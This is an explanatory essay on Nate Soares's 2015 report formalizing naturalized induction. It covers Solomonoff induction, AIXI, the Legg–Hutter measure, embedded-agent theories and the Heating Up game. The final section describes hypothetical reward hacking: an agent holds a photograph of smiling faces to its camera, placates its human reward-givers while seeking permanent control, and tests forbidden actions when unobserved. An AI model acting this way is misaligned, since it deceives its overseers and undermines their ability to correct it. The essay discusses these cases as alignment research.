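# Nate Soares's formalization of naturalized induction in MIRI's technical agenda

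## The report and the two earlier problems it builds on

Naturalized induction is the problem of how a reasoner should learn about a world that it is part of and whose physics carries out its thinking. People, robots and computer programs are all in this position, and researchers call such reasoners embedded agents. The best-known mathematical theory of ideal learning makes the simpler assumption that the learner is outside the world and receives data from it through a channel.

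In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) asked what an equally precise theory for embedded agents would have to contain. Nate Soares was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on making smarter-than-human AI safe. MIRI released the eight-page technical report on 22 January 2015, as the fifth of six on its research agenda, according to *New report*, its announcement that day. Soares takes two problems that already have exact statements, one about predicting and one about acting, and works out which parts of those statements no longer hold when the agent is inside the world. The report doesn't offer an algorithm or prove a theorem.

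### Where the problem came from

The problem had a name before Soares wrote about it. Rob Bensinger published five posts about it on LessWrong, an online forum, between December 2013 and March 2014. The ideas began with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, who posted his thoughts on Facebook and answered questions there for several hours. Bensinger worked out how to present the ideas, and Yudkowsky and others commented on the drafts.

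The opening post, *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (Bensinger, 2013), describes an imaginary reasoner called Cai, which receives colours in groups of four (such as cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta) and has to predict the next group. Cai supposes that the world is a 3x3 grid of white, black and gray tiles whose shades change by fixed laws, that Cai itself is the black tile in the middle, and that the four colours come from the four tiles touching it.

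Two hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen. Under Hypothesis A, each colour stands for one shade (cyan for black, yellow for white, magenta for gray), but the laws for how tiles change need several exceptions. Under Hypothesis B, the only law is that neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades, but Cai's senses are more complicated, because a gray tile to the north looks cyan, as if it were black. The hypotheses make different predictions about the tiles Cai cannot see and the colours Cai will see next.

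So besides a theory of physics, Cai needs what Bensinger calls a bridge hypothesis, a revisable guess about how Cai's data relate to things in the world, including the hardware that runs its own thinking. Simplicity in the physics trades off against simplicity in the bridge. A universe of one apricot can account for any experience if bridges may be arbitrarily complicated, with a separate one for each atom. If bridges must be trivial, Cai will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own sensations. Bensinger did not say where the balance lies. In the last post of the series, *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), an imagined critic objects that nobody has shown mathematically that simple physics plus simple bridges would work better than existing theories. Bensinger's stand-in calls this "a completely reasonable worry at this point".

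In the introduction to the collected posts, *Naturalized Induction*, Bensinger (2020) asks for an algorithm, or more broadly "a workable reasoning method", that lets a reasoner treat itself as fully embedded in the world it reasons about. Soares instead wanted a rule for scoring how well any given algorithm would learn about a world that contains it. We could have such a rule without knowing any algorithm that scores well. Without the rule, a plausible method like Bensinger's bridges is hard to assess, because there is no agreed standard for comparing one version with another.

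### Solomonoff's induction problem

In Soares's view, a good problem statement specifies the set of possible environments, a score for an agent in each environment, and a distribution that determines how much each environment counts towards the agent's total. He first applies this template to the theory of prediction that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

In Solomonoff's setting, the environment produces one bit per turn. The agent has seen all the earlier bits and states a probability that the next one will be 1. The environments are all the Turing machines that write bits on an output tape and never change them afterwards. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and anything a computer program can calculate, some Turing machine can calculate too. The set therefore includes every sequence that follows a computable rule, however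 complicated, but excludes sequences that follow no such rule. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that anyone who regards this set as universal has to believe that nature produces only computable patterns, a position he considers hard to evaluate.

The score of an agent A on an environment M is

S_M(A) = Σ_t [M_t log A_t + (1 − M_t) log(1 − A_t)]

where M_t is the bit that M writes on turn t and A_t is the probability that A gave to a 1. On any turn one of the two terms vanishes, so the agent earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The best possible score is zero, for an agent that was always certain and always right. One confident mistake costs an infinite amount. Soares notes that the sum need not converge when the environment writes bits for ever (an agent that always answers 0.5 loses the same amount every turn, without end), but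 he keeps it as a way of comparing agents.

The distribution is where the learning comes in. If only one environment counted, the winner would be whichever agent had that environment hard-coded. Soares follows Ockham's razor and gives simple environments more weight. His reason is a counting argument: there are 2^N possible explanations N bits long, so any particular long one should get a small share. To measure length he fixes a universal Turing machine U, a machine that can imitate any other from a description of it, and writes ⟨M⟩ for the number of bits needed to specify M to U. Each M gets weight 2^(−⟨M⟩). A distribution of this kind is a simplicity prior. The total score is then

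SI(A) = Σ_M 2^(−⟨M⟩) S_M(A)

and Solomonoff's induction problem, in Soares's version, is to find agents for which SI(A) is high.

A toy case shows how the parts fit together. Suppose that U needs one bit to specify a machine that writes 111 and stops, and two bits for a machine that writes 101 and stops. Their weights are 1/2 and 1/4; ignore every other machine. One agent always answers 0.5. Another uses Laplace's rule, which puts the probability of a 1 at (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of bits so far + 2). On 111 Laplace's rule gives the actual bits probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. On 101 it gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In natural logarithms the scores are:

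| Agent | Score on 111 (weight 1/2) | Score on 101 (weight 1/4) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | −2.08 | −2.08 | −1.56 |
| Laplace's rule | −1.39 | −2.48 | −1.31 |
| Solomonoff induction | −0.41 | −1.10 | −0.48 |

Laplace's rule scores 0.69 higher than the constant guess on 111 and about 0.41 lower on 101, and the gain counts double because 111 is the simpler environment. Laplace's rule would still score higher overall if the two environments had equal weight, though by less. If the weights were swapped, so that 101 counted as simpler, the constant guess would score higher, with −1.56 against −1.59 for Laplace's rule.

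The last row of the table belongs to the method that Solomonoff himself proposed. Solomonoff induction works as follows:

1. Start with every Turing machine, each carrying its weight from the simplicity prior.
2. When a bit arrives, discard every machine that has stopped or that wrote a different bit at that position.
3. Predict a 1 with probability equal to the share of the surviving weight that belongs to machines whose next bit is 1.
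4. Repeat from step 2.

In the toy case, both machines output 1 as their first bit, so the inductor predicts 1 with certainty. The machine that outputs 111 has two thirds of the weight and the one that outputs 101 has one third, so the inductor assigns a probability of 2/3 to the second bit being 1. Seeing that bit rules out one machine, so the inductor is certain about the third bit. No agent can do better here. An agent's score on a string is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole string, and its probabilities for 111 and 101 can add up to at most 1. The weighted sum of its scores is highest when those probabilities equal the weights, 2/3 and 1/3, as the inductor's do.

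Solomonoff proved in 1978 that, when all Turing machines are included, the inductor's predictions converge to the true probabilities if the data come from any computable probability distribution. Sterkenburg gives a related guarantee for predictors that average over a pool of others in this way. On any sequence, such a predictor's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of a given member of the pool by at most −log w, where w is that member's starting weight. With a weight of 2^(−⟨M⟩), this bound is ⟨M⟩ bits. For an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the inductor's extra loss is therefore at most 1,000 bits, however long the sequence runs.

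Sterkenburg argues that the inductor converges because it gives every environment *some* weight, and that it is unclear what Ockham's razor adds. The preference for short programs does determine the size of the guaranteed bound for each environment, but only relative to U, which can be chosen freely. A different universal machine could make 101 the shorter description and so reverse the ranking of the two simple agents in the table. Sterkenburg notes that the probabilities two machines assign to a particular sequence can differ by any ratio. Soares may be right that his weighting is the most natural one, but much still depends on the choice of U.

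Solomonoff induction is also uncomputable, because it learns every computable sequence and no computable predictor can do that. For any predictor that a computer could run, we can construct a sequence by choosing, at every step, a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never learns it. Sterkenburg traces this argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Since a Solomonoff inductor is uncomputable, it is not one of the machines it considers.

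Solomonoff described his method without starting from SI(A), and Soares reconstructed the problem that the method solves. There was no such method for embedded agents, so Soares wanted to start by defining the problem.

### Hutter's interaction problem

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's setting, in which the agent only observes, to an agent that also acts. Soares formalizes this extension using the same template. The environments are again Turing machines, but each now takes the list of the agent's actions so far and computes the next observation. Every observation includes a reward between 0 and 1. The distribution is again the simplicity prior.

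The score changes, and Soares takes the new one from Legg and Hutter (2007). Their paper, *Universal Intelligence*, sets out to define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter had to decide how to compare rewards now with rewards later. The usual method multiplies each reward by a constant factor for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.95, an agent plans about 20 steps ahead, and a reward of 0.7 that lies 100 steps away is worth about 0.004. Legg and Hutter rejected this method for a general measure because any fixed horizon is too short for some task. Planning five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Instead, they admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, whatever the agent does. An environment that gives rewards forever must then give shrinking amounts, so the environment itself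 determines the trade-off between early and late reward.

The score R_M(A) is simply the total reward that agent A collects in environment M, and the overall measure is

LH(A) = Σ_M 2^(−⟨M⟩) R_M(A)

with the sum running over the environments that respect the cap. This is the Legg–Hutter measure, and Soares uses the name "Hutter's interaction problem" for the search for agents that score highly on it.

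Hutter's own proposal for such an agent is AIXI. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes it as a combination of sequential decision theory, which covers how to act given known probabilities, and Solomonoff induction, which supplies probabilities when they are unknown. AIXI keeps a simplicity prior over environments and discards those that conflict with its history. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward over the rest of its life, and repeats the process after each new observation.

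Soares's description of the planning step differs from Hutter's. In the report, AIXI considers every possible *sequence* of h actions, computes the expected reward of each, and outputs the first action of the best one. Hutter's agent plans a response to each observation it might receive. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the agent must alternate between averaging over observations and maximizing over actions in chronological order, much as a chess program alternates between its own moves and its opponent's. The formula in Wyeth and Hutter (2025), *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, has the same structure. It maximizes over the current action, sums over the percepts that could follow, maximizes over the next action after each of those, and continues this way to the end.

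The two descriptions can lead to different behaviour. Suppose that one of two boxes, with equal probability, holds a reward of 1. On the first turn the agent can either take a sure 0.6 and end the game, or look at a light that shows which box is full and then open one. A fixed sequence such as "look, then open the left box" cannot use what the light shows, so its expected reward is 0.5, and an agent that compares fixed sequences takes the 0.6. Hutter's agent plans to open whichever box the light indicates, expects a reward of 1, and looks. Replanning on every turn does not help the agent in Soares's version, because it has already ended the game on the first turn. Describing the agent as comparing fixed sequences is a slip in the summary of the solution, but the definition of LH(A) does not depend on it.

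Soares raises a difficulty of his own about the horizon h, which he calls "both arbitrary and disconcerting". Suppose a button gives −1 when pressed, +10 after h steps, and −100 one step later. (The example is informal, since these figures fall outside the permitted range for rewards.) AIXI with horizon h counts the −1 and the +10 but not the −100, so it expects a net gain of 9. Even after it has learned how the button works, it keeps pressing and loses 91 each time. Such a button can be built for any h. The Legg–Hutter measure contains no horizon, so an agent with a fixed one is not quite ideal by that measure. Soares treats this as a minor quibble, and it does look repairable, since Wyeth and Hutter note that with discounting the same planning formula extends to an infinite horizon.

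AIXI is uncomputable too. Hutter describes it as limit-computable, meaning that a program can make a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that eventually settles on the right one, but there is no way for the program to detect when this has happened. According to Wyeth and Hutter, finding the exact action may be even harder than that, unless a nearly best action is acceptable. Researchers have nonetheless built working programs based on the AIXI model. The most capable one Hutter could point to in 2012 learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

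Soares thought highly of this work. He wrote that if real agents faced Hutter's interaction problem, general intelligence would reduce to approximating AIXI. But he objected that a real agent is part of the world it learns about and acts on, and neither Solomonoff's problem nor Hutter's allows for this.

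## Naturalized induction: which worlds could contain the agent, and how likely each is

Naturalized induction is the problem of prediction for an agent whose environment contains and computes it. Soares regards all three parts of the problem statement as open: the set of environments, the probability distribution over them, and the score. The score depends on what counts as success for an agent that can alter its own sensors, but the set and the distribution are hard to specify even for an agent that only observes and predicts.

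### Which worlds belong in the set

In Solomonoff's problem, every Turing machine is a possible environment, but almost all of them are irrelevant to an embedded agent. For example, a machine that writes 111 and stops contains nothing that could reason, so it makes no sense to ask how well an agent inside it would learn. Soares suggests that the set of environments might depend on the algorithm being scored and include only the Turing machines that embed it.

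The difficulty is defining "embed". A Turing machine is a table of rules and a tape of symbols, and no part of the tape is labelled as the agent. If we require A's code to appear on the tape symbol for symbol, we exclude a world where a brain carries out the same reasoning as A. If we accept any correspondence between the machine's states and A's, then even a machine that only counts upwards embeds every agent, because we can pair the number 1 with the first state in a run of A, 2 with the second, and so on. Bensinger's apricot, which could account for any experience given a complicated enough bridge, has the same problem. A good definition has to lie somewhere in between, and it also has to identify what in the world corresponds to the "turns" and "observations" that are given in Solomonoff's setting.

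Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had already tried a radical version in 2012, in which the agent is just a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Soares objected that their formula requires a distribution that already describes our beliefs about the environment, which is much of what he wanted to find. Wyeth and Hutter think the model may capture every problem of embeddedness but doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

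The set must also contain the real world. The Standard Model of particle physics seems to be computable to any finite precision, so perhaps the Turing machines are enough. Soares was unwilling to build in that assumption, since the world once looked Newtonian to scientists too. To surpass its programmers' knowledge of science, an agent must be able to discover that their physics was wrong, and it can't if they left the right theory out of the set. By contrast, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, consider any enlargement beyond the computable universes a drawback, acceptable only as far as their theory of embedded agents needs it.

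### How much weight each world gets

Soares wants simpler worlds to get more weight, as they do under 2^(−⟨M⟩). But that formula requires a finite description, so it can't assign a weight to worlds that no finite program describes, which we might include out of caution about physics.

Even for computable worlds, the weight a hypothesis gets depends on whether it is written in terms of observations or physics. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who proposed a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism in 2021, give the example of a towel thrown over a camera. In terms of observations, "every pixel is black" is a very simple event. A hypothesis that the world behaves normally until every pixel goes black, and then behaves quite differently, is therefore only slightly longer than the normal hypothesis, so an agent like AIXI has to take it seriously. In terms of physics, the same event is an intricate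 arrangement of towel, lens and circuitry. A law of nature that referred to it would be very long and would get almost no weight, which is surely right.

Soares also hoped that a formal statement would shed light on how a reasoner's existence should affect its beliefs. Limiting the set to worlds that embed A partly answers this by ruling out every world without A. It doesn't settle whether a world should be more likely if it runs A more times. Suppose two worlds are equally simple, but one runs A once and the other runs it a thousand times. The restriction leaves them equally likely, but A might argue that it is a thousand times as likely to find itself in the second. Kosoy and Appel point out that existence can also be ordinary evidence. The theory of evolution gains support from explaining why we are here, and we can then use it to predict that bacteria will become resistant to antibiotics.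 An agent that takes its own existence as an axiom has nothing to explain, so it can't learn in this way.

### The inductor that rules itself out

Solomonoff induction works because the inductor is bigger than its environment, which an agent that is part of its environment can't be. The inductor considers every Turing machine, and one of them is the real world. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call agents like this inductor "dualistic" because they seem to be made of different and more powerful stuff than the world they study.

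Soares shows that the problem remains even if the inductor considers only programs shorter than l bits and runs each for at most t steps per turn. Suppose l is 20 and t is 1,000. There are about a million programs under 20 bits long, so running them all for 1,000 steps each may take about a billion steps per turn. A world that contains the inductor has to perform those steps too, but the inductor has excluded every world that takes more than 1,000 steps per turn. It therefore assigns probability zero to every world that could run it, and no observation can change that, because Bayesian updating only multiplies existing probabilities.

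More computing power doesn't help, because if we raise the limit to a billion steps, the inductor may need 10^15. A more efficient inductor could take fewer steps, since many short programs stop early, but the argument holds as long as the inductor takes longer than the slowest world it considers.

A hypothesis can predict well without being true. A weather forecast doesn't track every molecule of air, and a program that predicts a robot's camera may not need to simulate the robot's processor. The guarantee Sterkenburg gives for predictors of this kind holds on any sequence, even if none of the hypotheses is true. For example, if a hypothesis with a starting weight of 2^(−15) assigns a probability of 0.9 to what actually happens on each of 10,000 turns, its total log loss is about 1,520 bits, and the total for an inductor that includes it is at most 15 bits higher.

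For this to work, the hypotheses have to assign probabilities. In the deterministic version that Soares describes, the inductor throws out a machine at its first wrong bit, however good its record. If the list is finite and none of the machines is exactly right, the inductor eventually throws them all out and can't predict anything.

The guarantee is also limited to doing nearly as well as the inductor's best hypothesis, which may be a poor one, on the observations that actually arrive. A robot that has always stayed dry might perfectly predict its camera's input using hypotheses in which its processor doesn't exist, but those hypotheses wouldn't help it decide whether to wade into a river. I take Soares's conclusion to be that the bounded inductor may forecast decently but can't learn the facts about itself on which its survival depends.

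Stronger guarantees need realizability (also called a grain of truth), the assumption that the true world is among the hypotheses and has nonzero weight. The bounded inductor violates this assumption by design. When the assumption holds, a Bayesian predictor's forecasts converge to the true probabilities for the whole future, a result that Meulemans and colleagues take from a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins.

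Soares concluded that an embedded agent has to reason about worlds it cannot compute. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows. For example, we can know every line of a program and still not know what it will print after 10^15 steps. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because it treats anything that follows from a certainty as certain. An inductor that could handle logical uncertainty might consider the program that is its world and estimate the output without running it. Soares thought that a version of Solomonoff induction might work this way, but in 2015 there was no satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty to base it on.

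### Reflective oracles

Another way to get a grain of truth is to leave the agent unbounded and expand the set of worlds it considers to include ones that contain it. AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so it never considers a world that contains AIXI. In August 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano published the reflective oracle, a construction that solves this problem. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used it the same year to build new versions of Solomonoff induction and AIXI.

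An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?", where the program in question may consult the same oracle. The oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly p, which lets it handle programs that act against its answers. For example, suppose a program asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, and then does the opposite. A fixed answer would be wrong, because the program outputs 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if it answers no. But if the oracle flips a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so the random answer is allowed.

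The agent and its environment can now both be programs with access to the oracle, so the agent's hypotheses include worlds that contain it. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, so successive guesses can approach its answers. Wyeth and Hutter rate the approach highly because limit computability gives the agent an algorithm that can improve for as long as it runs, a better result than anyone has shown for AIXI itself. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor extend the work and construct an agent that predicts itself and has consistent beliefs about its own policy.

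This solves the problem of realizability but not the problem of size. Soares asked about an agent smaller than its world, and this approach instead enlarges the world to match the agent. The agent still has unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter call a serious limitation, and no physical system could consult the oracle exactly.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Wyeth and Hutter also studied a more direct change to AIXI. Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as inputs from outside and predicts only the percepts that follow. Their "joint AIXI" applies Solomonoff's distribution to the whole history, as if one program had produced both the actions and the percepts. Researchers had generally assumed this would fail, but nobody had proved it.

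Realizability is again the difficulty, because joint AIXI's actions come from a process outside its set of hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. In their example, each action is a 0 or a 1, and the environment returns it as the reward and gives the agent nothing else to observe. For some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never settles on this copying rule, and its confidence that the reward will match the action falls short of certainty by some fixed amount infinitely often. Ordinary AIXI has an advantage here because its hypotheses take the actions as given and only have to explain the copying. Joint AIXI's hypotheses also have to account for the actions, and no program can generate this sequence.

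Some programs in Solomonoff's mixture stop or get stuck, so the probabilities it gives to the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Normalization corrects this by dividing each probability by their sum, so 0.6 and 0.1 become about 0.86 and 0.14. The normalized predictor learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. The negative result also doesn't show that joint AIXI would fail in practice, since it might never choose the actions that make its predictor fail.

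Meulemans and colleagues combine self-prediction with oracles, which removes the need for an adversary. Each of their hypotheses is a "universe", a single program that writes out the agent's actions and percepts (observations with rewards) in turn. Shorter programs get more weight. The programs can consult either a reflective oracle or a new device that answers questions about the agent's own prediction model. That model averages over programs that consult the device, so the definition is circular, and their central proof shows that a consistent solution exists. With the new device, the hypotheses include universes that contain close approximations of the ideal agent, but the device allows only a limited number of questions per output bit, which rules out planning over an infinite future.

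A prior over whole universes also weights worlds differently. If the agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe, adding an exact copy of the agent to a universe takes far fewer than 1,000 extra bits, because the description can reuse the agent's code. The prior therefore favours worlds in which other agents resemble this one, and the agent's own choices become evidence about theirs, so two copies can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Treating its choices as evidence can also trap an agent. It may start out believing that any departure from its usual behaviour is a sign of living in a universe with little reward, in which case it never departs and never finds out whether the belief is true. This can happen even if the prior gives the true universe a nonzero probability.

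Meulemans and colleagues explicitly leave out changes to the agent's policy, whether the agent makes them or the world does. Their set of universes includes every computable history, so some contain an agent that behaves differently after a blow to the head. But the agent in their theorems follows one fixed policy throughout. They also fix the sets of possible actions and percepts in advance, along with a code for reading them off the universe's output. Because every output then counts as a history of the agent, they don't have to say what it means for a physical process to embed an algorithm, and they leave Soares's question unanswered.

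### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

In Kosoy and Appel's theory, a hypothesis describes the state of the physical world, the outputs of programs, and how the two are related. Different hypotheses may describe the physical world in entirely different terms, so the theory allows for unknown physics. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines which programs the world is running.

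The idea is that a running program leaves traces. Suppose an agent doesn't know whether a certain program outputs 0 or 1. It gives a lamp a 0.9 probability of being red if the output is 0, and a 0.2 probability if the output is 1. Since the lamp's color depends on the output, something in the world is probably computing that output. The two forecasts overlap by 0.3, so the bridge transform caps the probability that the program isn't running at 0.3. If the forecasts were identical, the lamp would be no evidence that the program is running, and the cap would be 1.

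The agent finds itself by applying this test to its own source code, to determine which inputs the world is running it on. The machine that only counts upwards no longer passes as an agent, because it would count the same way whatever the agent's code would output. A brain that does the same reasoning passes, provided what happens next depends on the result. Of these theories, this one comes closest to defining "embed", although Kosoy and Appel, too, fix the possible actions and observations in advance.

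The test needs more than ordinary probability. It changes a program's output while holding the physical state fixed, and checks whether the result still fits the hypothesis. A single probability distribution already specifies how likely each output is, so any such change conflicts with it, and the test would count practically every program as running. Kosoy and Appel therefore use Knightian uncertainty, or uncertainty without definite odds. A hypothesis becomes a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each policy by the worst of them. Kosoy argues that an embedded agent needs this anyway, because it can't have a complete description of something larger than itself. A set of distributions can describe some features of the world correctly and leave the rest unspecified. Kosoy and Appel suggest weighting hypotheses with a simplicity prior, but Kosoy considers finding the right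 prior a big open problem.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism has an awkward consequence called the monotonicity principle, which says that the agent can never judge an outcome to be worse because more programs are running. The bridge transform can show that a program is running but never that it isn't, since a closer look at the world might always reveal more. An agent that plans for the worst case therefore has to assume that any program it would hate is already running, so it gains nothing by preventing one. The destruction of everything is then the worst possible outcome, and for a selfish agent so is its own death. Yet people can easily imagine worlds so full of suffering that an empty one would be better. Kosoy accepts this as the strongest objection to the theory. A year later, Kosoy wrote that every solution then available meant accepting something philosophically strange, but still called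 the theory a best guess about naturalized induction. In April 2025, Marcus Ogren published new definitions in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* that remove the monotonicity requirement.

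## Scoring an agent inside its world, and ontology identification

In Solomonoff's induction problem, an agent gets a logarithmic score for predicting the bits that arrive. An embedded agent can influence which bits arrive, and the world can change the agent. Soares asked whether such an agent should score better for building new sensors, or for making its surroundings easier to predict, and he left both questions open.

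The old rule gives bad answers to both. Every uncertain prediction lowers the score, so a robot that has to predict its camera's input does best by taping over the lens, because the picture is then always black and its score stops falling. If the robot instead builds a second sensor, which sends one bit per turn that it can predict with 90% reliability, its score falls by about 0.33 per turn (in natural logarithms), or 325 over 1,000 turns, however useful the bits are. Rewarding the robot for surprising data would be no better, because it could score well by watching coin flips forever.

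Scoring is also difficult when the agent can be damaged. Suppose a falling rock hits the robot on turn 500 and it answers 0.5 to everything afterward. If those later answers count, the score partly measures how well the robot avoids rocks. If they don't, a robot that gets itself destroyed on turn 10 will probably outscore one that predicts well for years, because extra turns can only lower the total. Sequences can end in Solomonoff's setting too, but the predictor has no influence over when.

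We can't fix the rule without deciding what we want the robot to do about lenses, sensors and rocks, so a score for prediction depends on a score for action.

### The Heating Up game

Soares uses a game to illustrate the problem of scoring actions. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but it requires reversing a hash. This means finding an input that produces a given scrambled output, which normally takes an enormous search. The box also has a thermometer and destroys all the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat.

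The Legg–Hutter measure cannot include this game. Its environments receive only the list of the agent's actions, and nothing about how the agent chose them. Suppose that searching for X always overheats the agent, and compare four players:

| Player | Action | Prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one prize immediately | P | 1 |
| Searches for X, gives up, takes one prize | P | 0 |
| Searches for X and finds it | X | 0 |
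| Already has the answer to the hash in memory | X | 10 |

An environment that receives only actions has to give the first two players the same reward as each other, and likewise the last two. In this game, the heat depends on the computation behind the action. If it depended only on the action, an ordinary environment that gave no reward for X would be enough.

Adding the temperature to the agent's observations doesn't help. The environment would have to compute the thermometer reading from the list of actions alone, so both players who choose P would get the same reading. We could make heat part of the action, so that an agent outputs "X, cool" or "X, hot". The environment could then pay the right amounts, but nothing would connect the heat an agent declares with the computation it does. AIXI, which does an infinite amount of computation, would choose "X, cool". To connect the two, the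 environment would have to run the agent's program on some particular hardware, which would make it a world that contains the agent.

Bensinger considered a similar patch in *The Problem with AIXI*. An imaginary defender of AIXI suggests a scanner that passes over the machine's transistors and feeds their states to AIXI as extra input. AIXI could learn to predict the scanner very accurately. But AIXI's defining equation assumes that its future actions will come from correctly updating on its memories, and no scanner reading can change that assumption. AIXI might correctly predict what the scanner will show after an anvil lands on the machine, and still expect to go on thinking clearly afterwards.

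### What the agent could have done

Soares says that to score a player of the Heating Up game, we have to locate it within the environment and then compare its result with what it "could have done". Both steps are easy in Hutter's setting, because the inputs and outputs are labelled in advance and we can run the environment on any list of actions.

A deterministic agent in a deterministic world has only one history. If it takes a single prize, the world's laws and starting state rule out any other choice. In ordinary logic a false premise implies every statement, so "if it had chosen X, it would have won ten prizes" and "if it had chosen X, the moon would have exploded" are both true.

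We might imagine changing the agent's output to X at the last moment. The agent would still be cool and would win ten prizes, so producing X would seem to generate no heat. We might instead imagine replacing the whole program with one that has the answer built in. That program would win ten prizes, but nobody could have written it without first reversing the hash or guessing the answer. Soares says that whether a clever agent could compute X without overheating depends on the specific environment and the agent's hardware. He offers no general method for answering such questions.

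Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009, thought it already dealt with this problem. An agent using UDT treats its decision as a mathematical fact about what an algorithm outputs for a given input. Mathematical facts have physical consequences. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no computer searching for a counterexample will ever find one, whatever the computer is made of. The agent can therefore consider what would follow from each possible output in each possible universe, and choose the output with the best consequences. It doesn't need to be told which atoms are "itself", because its choice has consequences wherever something computes the algorithm. In the comments on Bensinger's series, Dai asked whether Bensinger was spending a lot of time on a problem already solved.

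Yudkowsky replied that UDT might cover part of the problem. But it doesn't supply a prior over universes, or explain how to recognize a process that does the same computation as the agent, or how to reason about a world too big to simulate. The version Yudkowsky used also chooses a fixed mapping from sensory inputs to actions, so it isn't clear what should happen when the agent adds a sensor. Dai answered that reducing a problem to one we have to solve anyway counts as solving it. Yudkowsky disagreed, and the Heating Up game supports him, because UDT requires the agent to work out what would follow if its algorithm output X, which is the hard part of the game.

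*Naturalized induction – a challenge for evidential and causal decision theory* gives an example of how much recognizing oneself can matter. Two similar agents sit in separate rooms, each with a button. The first agent's button creates 1 unit of value and the second's destroys 50. You know that you are the first agent. If the second also counts as you, you shouldn't press, because both buttons would be pressed, for a total of −49. If it doesn't, you should press under causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes. Under evidential decision theory, you still shouldn't, because your pressing is evidence that the similar agent presses too.

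According to the post, there may not always be a fact about whether a physical process runs a particular algorithm. The post suggests avoiding the question by having the agent act as if it were a non-physical copy of itself that exists in every possible world and affects events only through correlation. One drawback is that the agent will refuse to press a harmless button because of the damage a similar button would do in some other possible world, even if that world obviously doesn't contain the agent.

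Researchers had already tried to write down scores for embedded agents before Soares's report. The measure in Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) has room for heat, because the environment can modify the agent and limits it in time and space, but it leaves the distribution over environments to be filled in. In early 2014, *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* treated the score as the answer to a designer's question, "what should I program into my robot?" The method has three steps:

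1. The designer writes a rough model of the universe, including the robot. A hypothesis of length L that agrees with this model for a time T gets weight 2^(−L)(1 − e^(−T/t)), where t is how long the designer expects the model to hold. The second factor is 63% if T equals t, and just under 10% if T is a tenth of t.
2. A fixed rule reads the robot's program off the history of the universe, for example by taking whatever was in its memory at the start.
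3. A program's score is the expected value of the universe on the supposition that this program was the one loaded. If the supposition is false, the calculation uses only as much reasoning as it can without finding a contradiction.

A program that overheats would get a low score under this method, because the heat is a consequence of loading it. As the post points out, a physically realized computation always has "time cost and side-effects". But the post also uses the designer's rough model to define the robot's goals, which is a problem if the model is wrong. The post's author found other faults and proposed a replacement in March 2014. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* later described most of the major open problems in this line of work as "wide open".

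### Why observations are not enough to state a goal

Soares's second objection to the Legg–Hutter measure applies even if the agent is cleanly separated from its environment. The measure adds up rewards, and rewards are part of what the agent observes. Suppose the agent's input is a video stream, and it gets a reward only when the video shows smiling human faces. An agent with a high Legg–Hutter score will very likely put a photograph of smiling people in front of the camera and make sure it stays there.

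A better test for faces would only require a more convincing fake. If two worlds produce the same video, one with happy people and one with a photograph, any rule that depends only on the video must give them the same score. The agent will make people happy only if that is the easiest way to get the right picture. Soares thinks this is almost impossible to guarantee, because search processes find methods that their designers never considered. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an evolutionary search that was supposed to design an oscillator but instead used the tracks on a circuit board as a radio and amplified the signals from nearby computers.

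Soares expects that having people give out the rewards and punish any attempt to interfere with the camera would work for a while. But once the agent works out that people control its rewards, the best way to get more is to keep them satisfied while looking for a way to take control permanently. Punishment teaches the agent that getting caught reduces its reward, but it doesn't make the agent care about anything beyond the reward. Bensinger makes a related point about teaching AIXI to avoid cliffs. AIXI would notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button, and would have reason to test whether cliffs are safe when nobody is watching.

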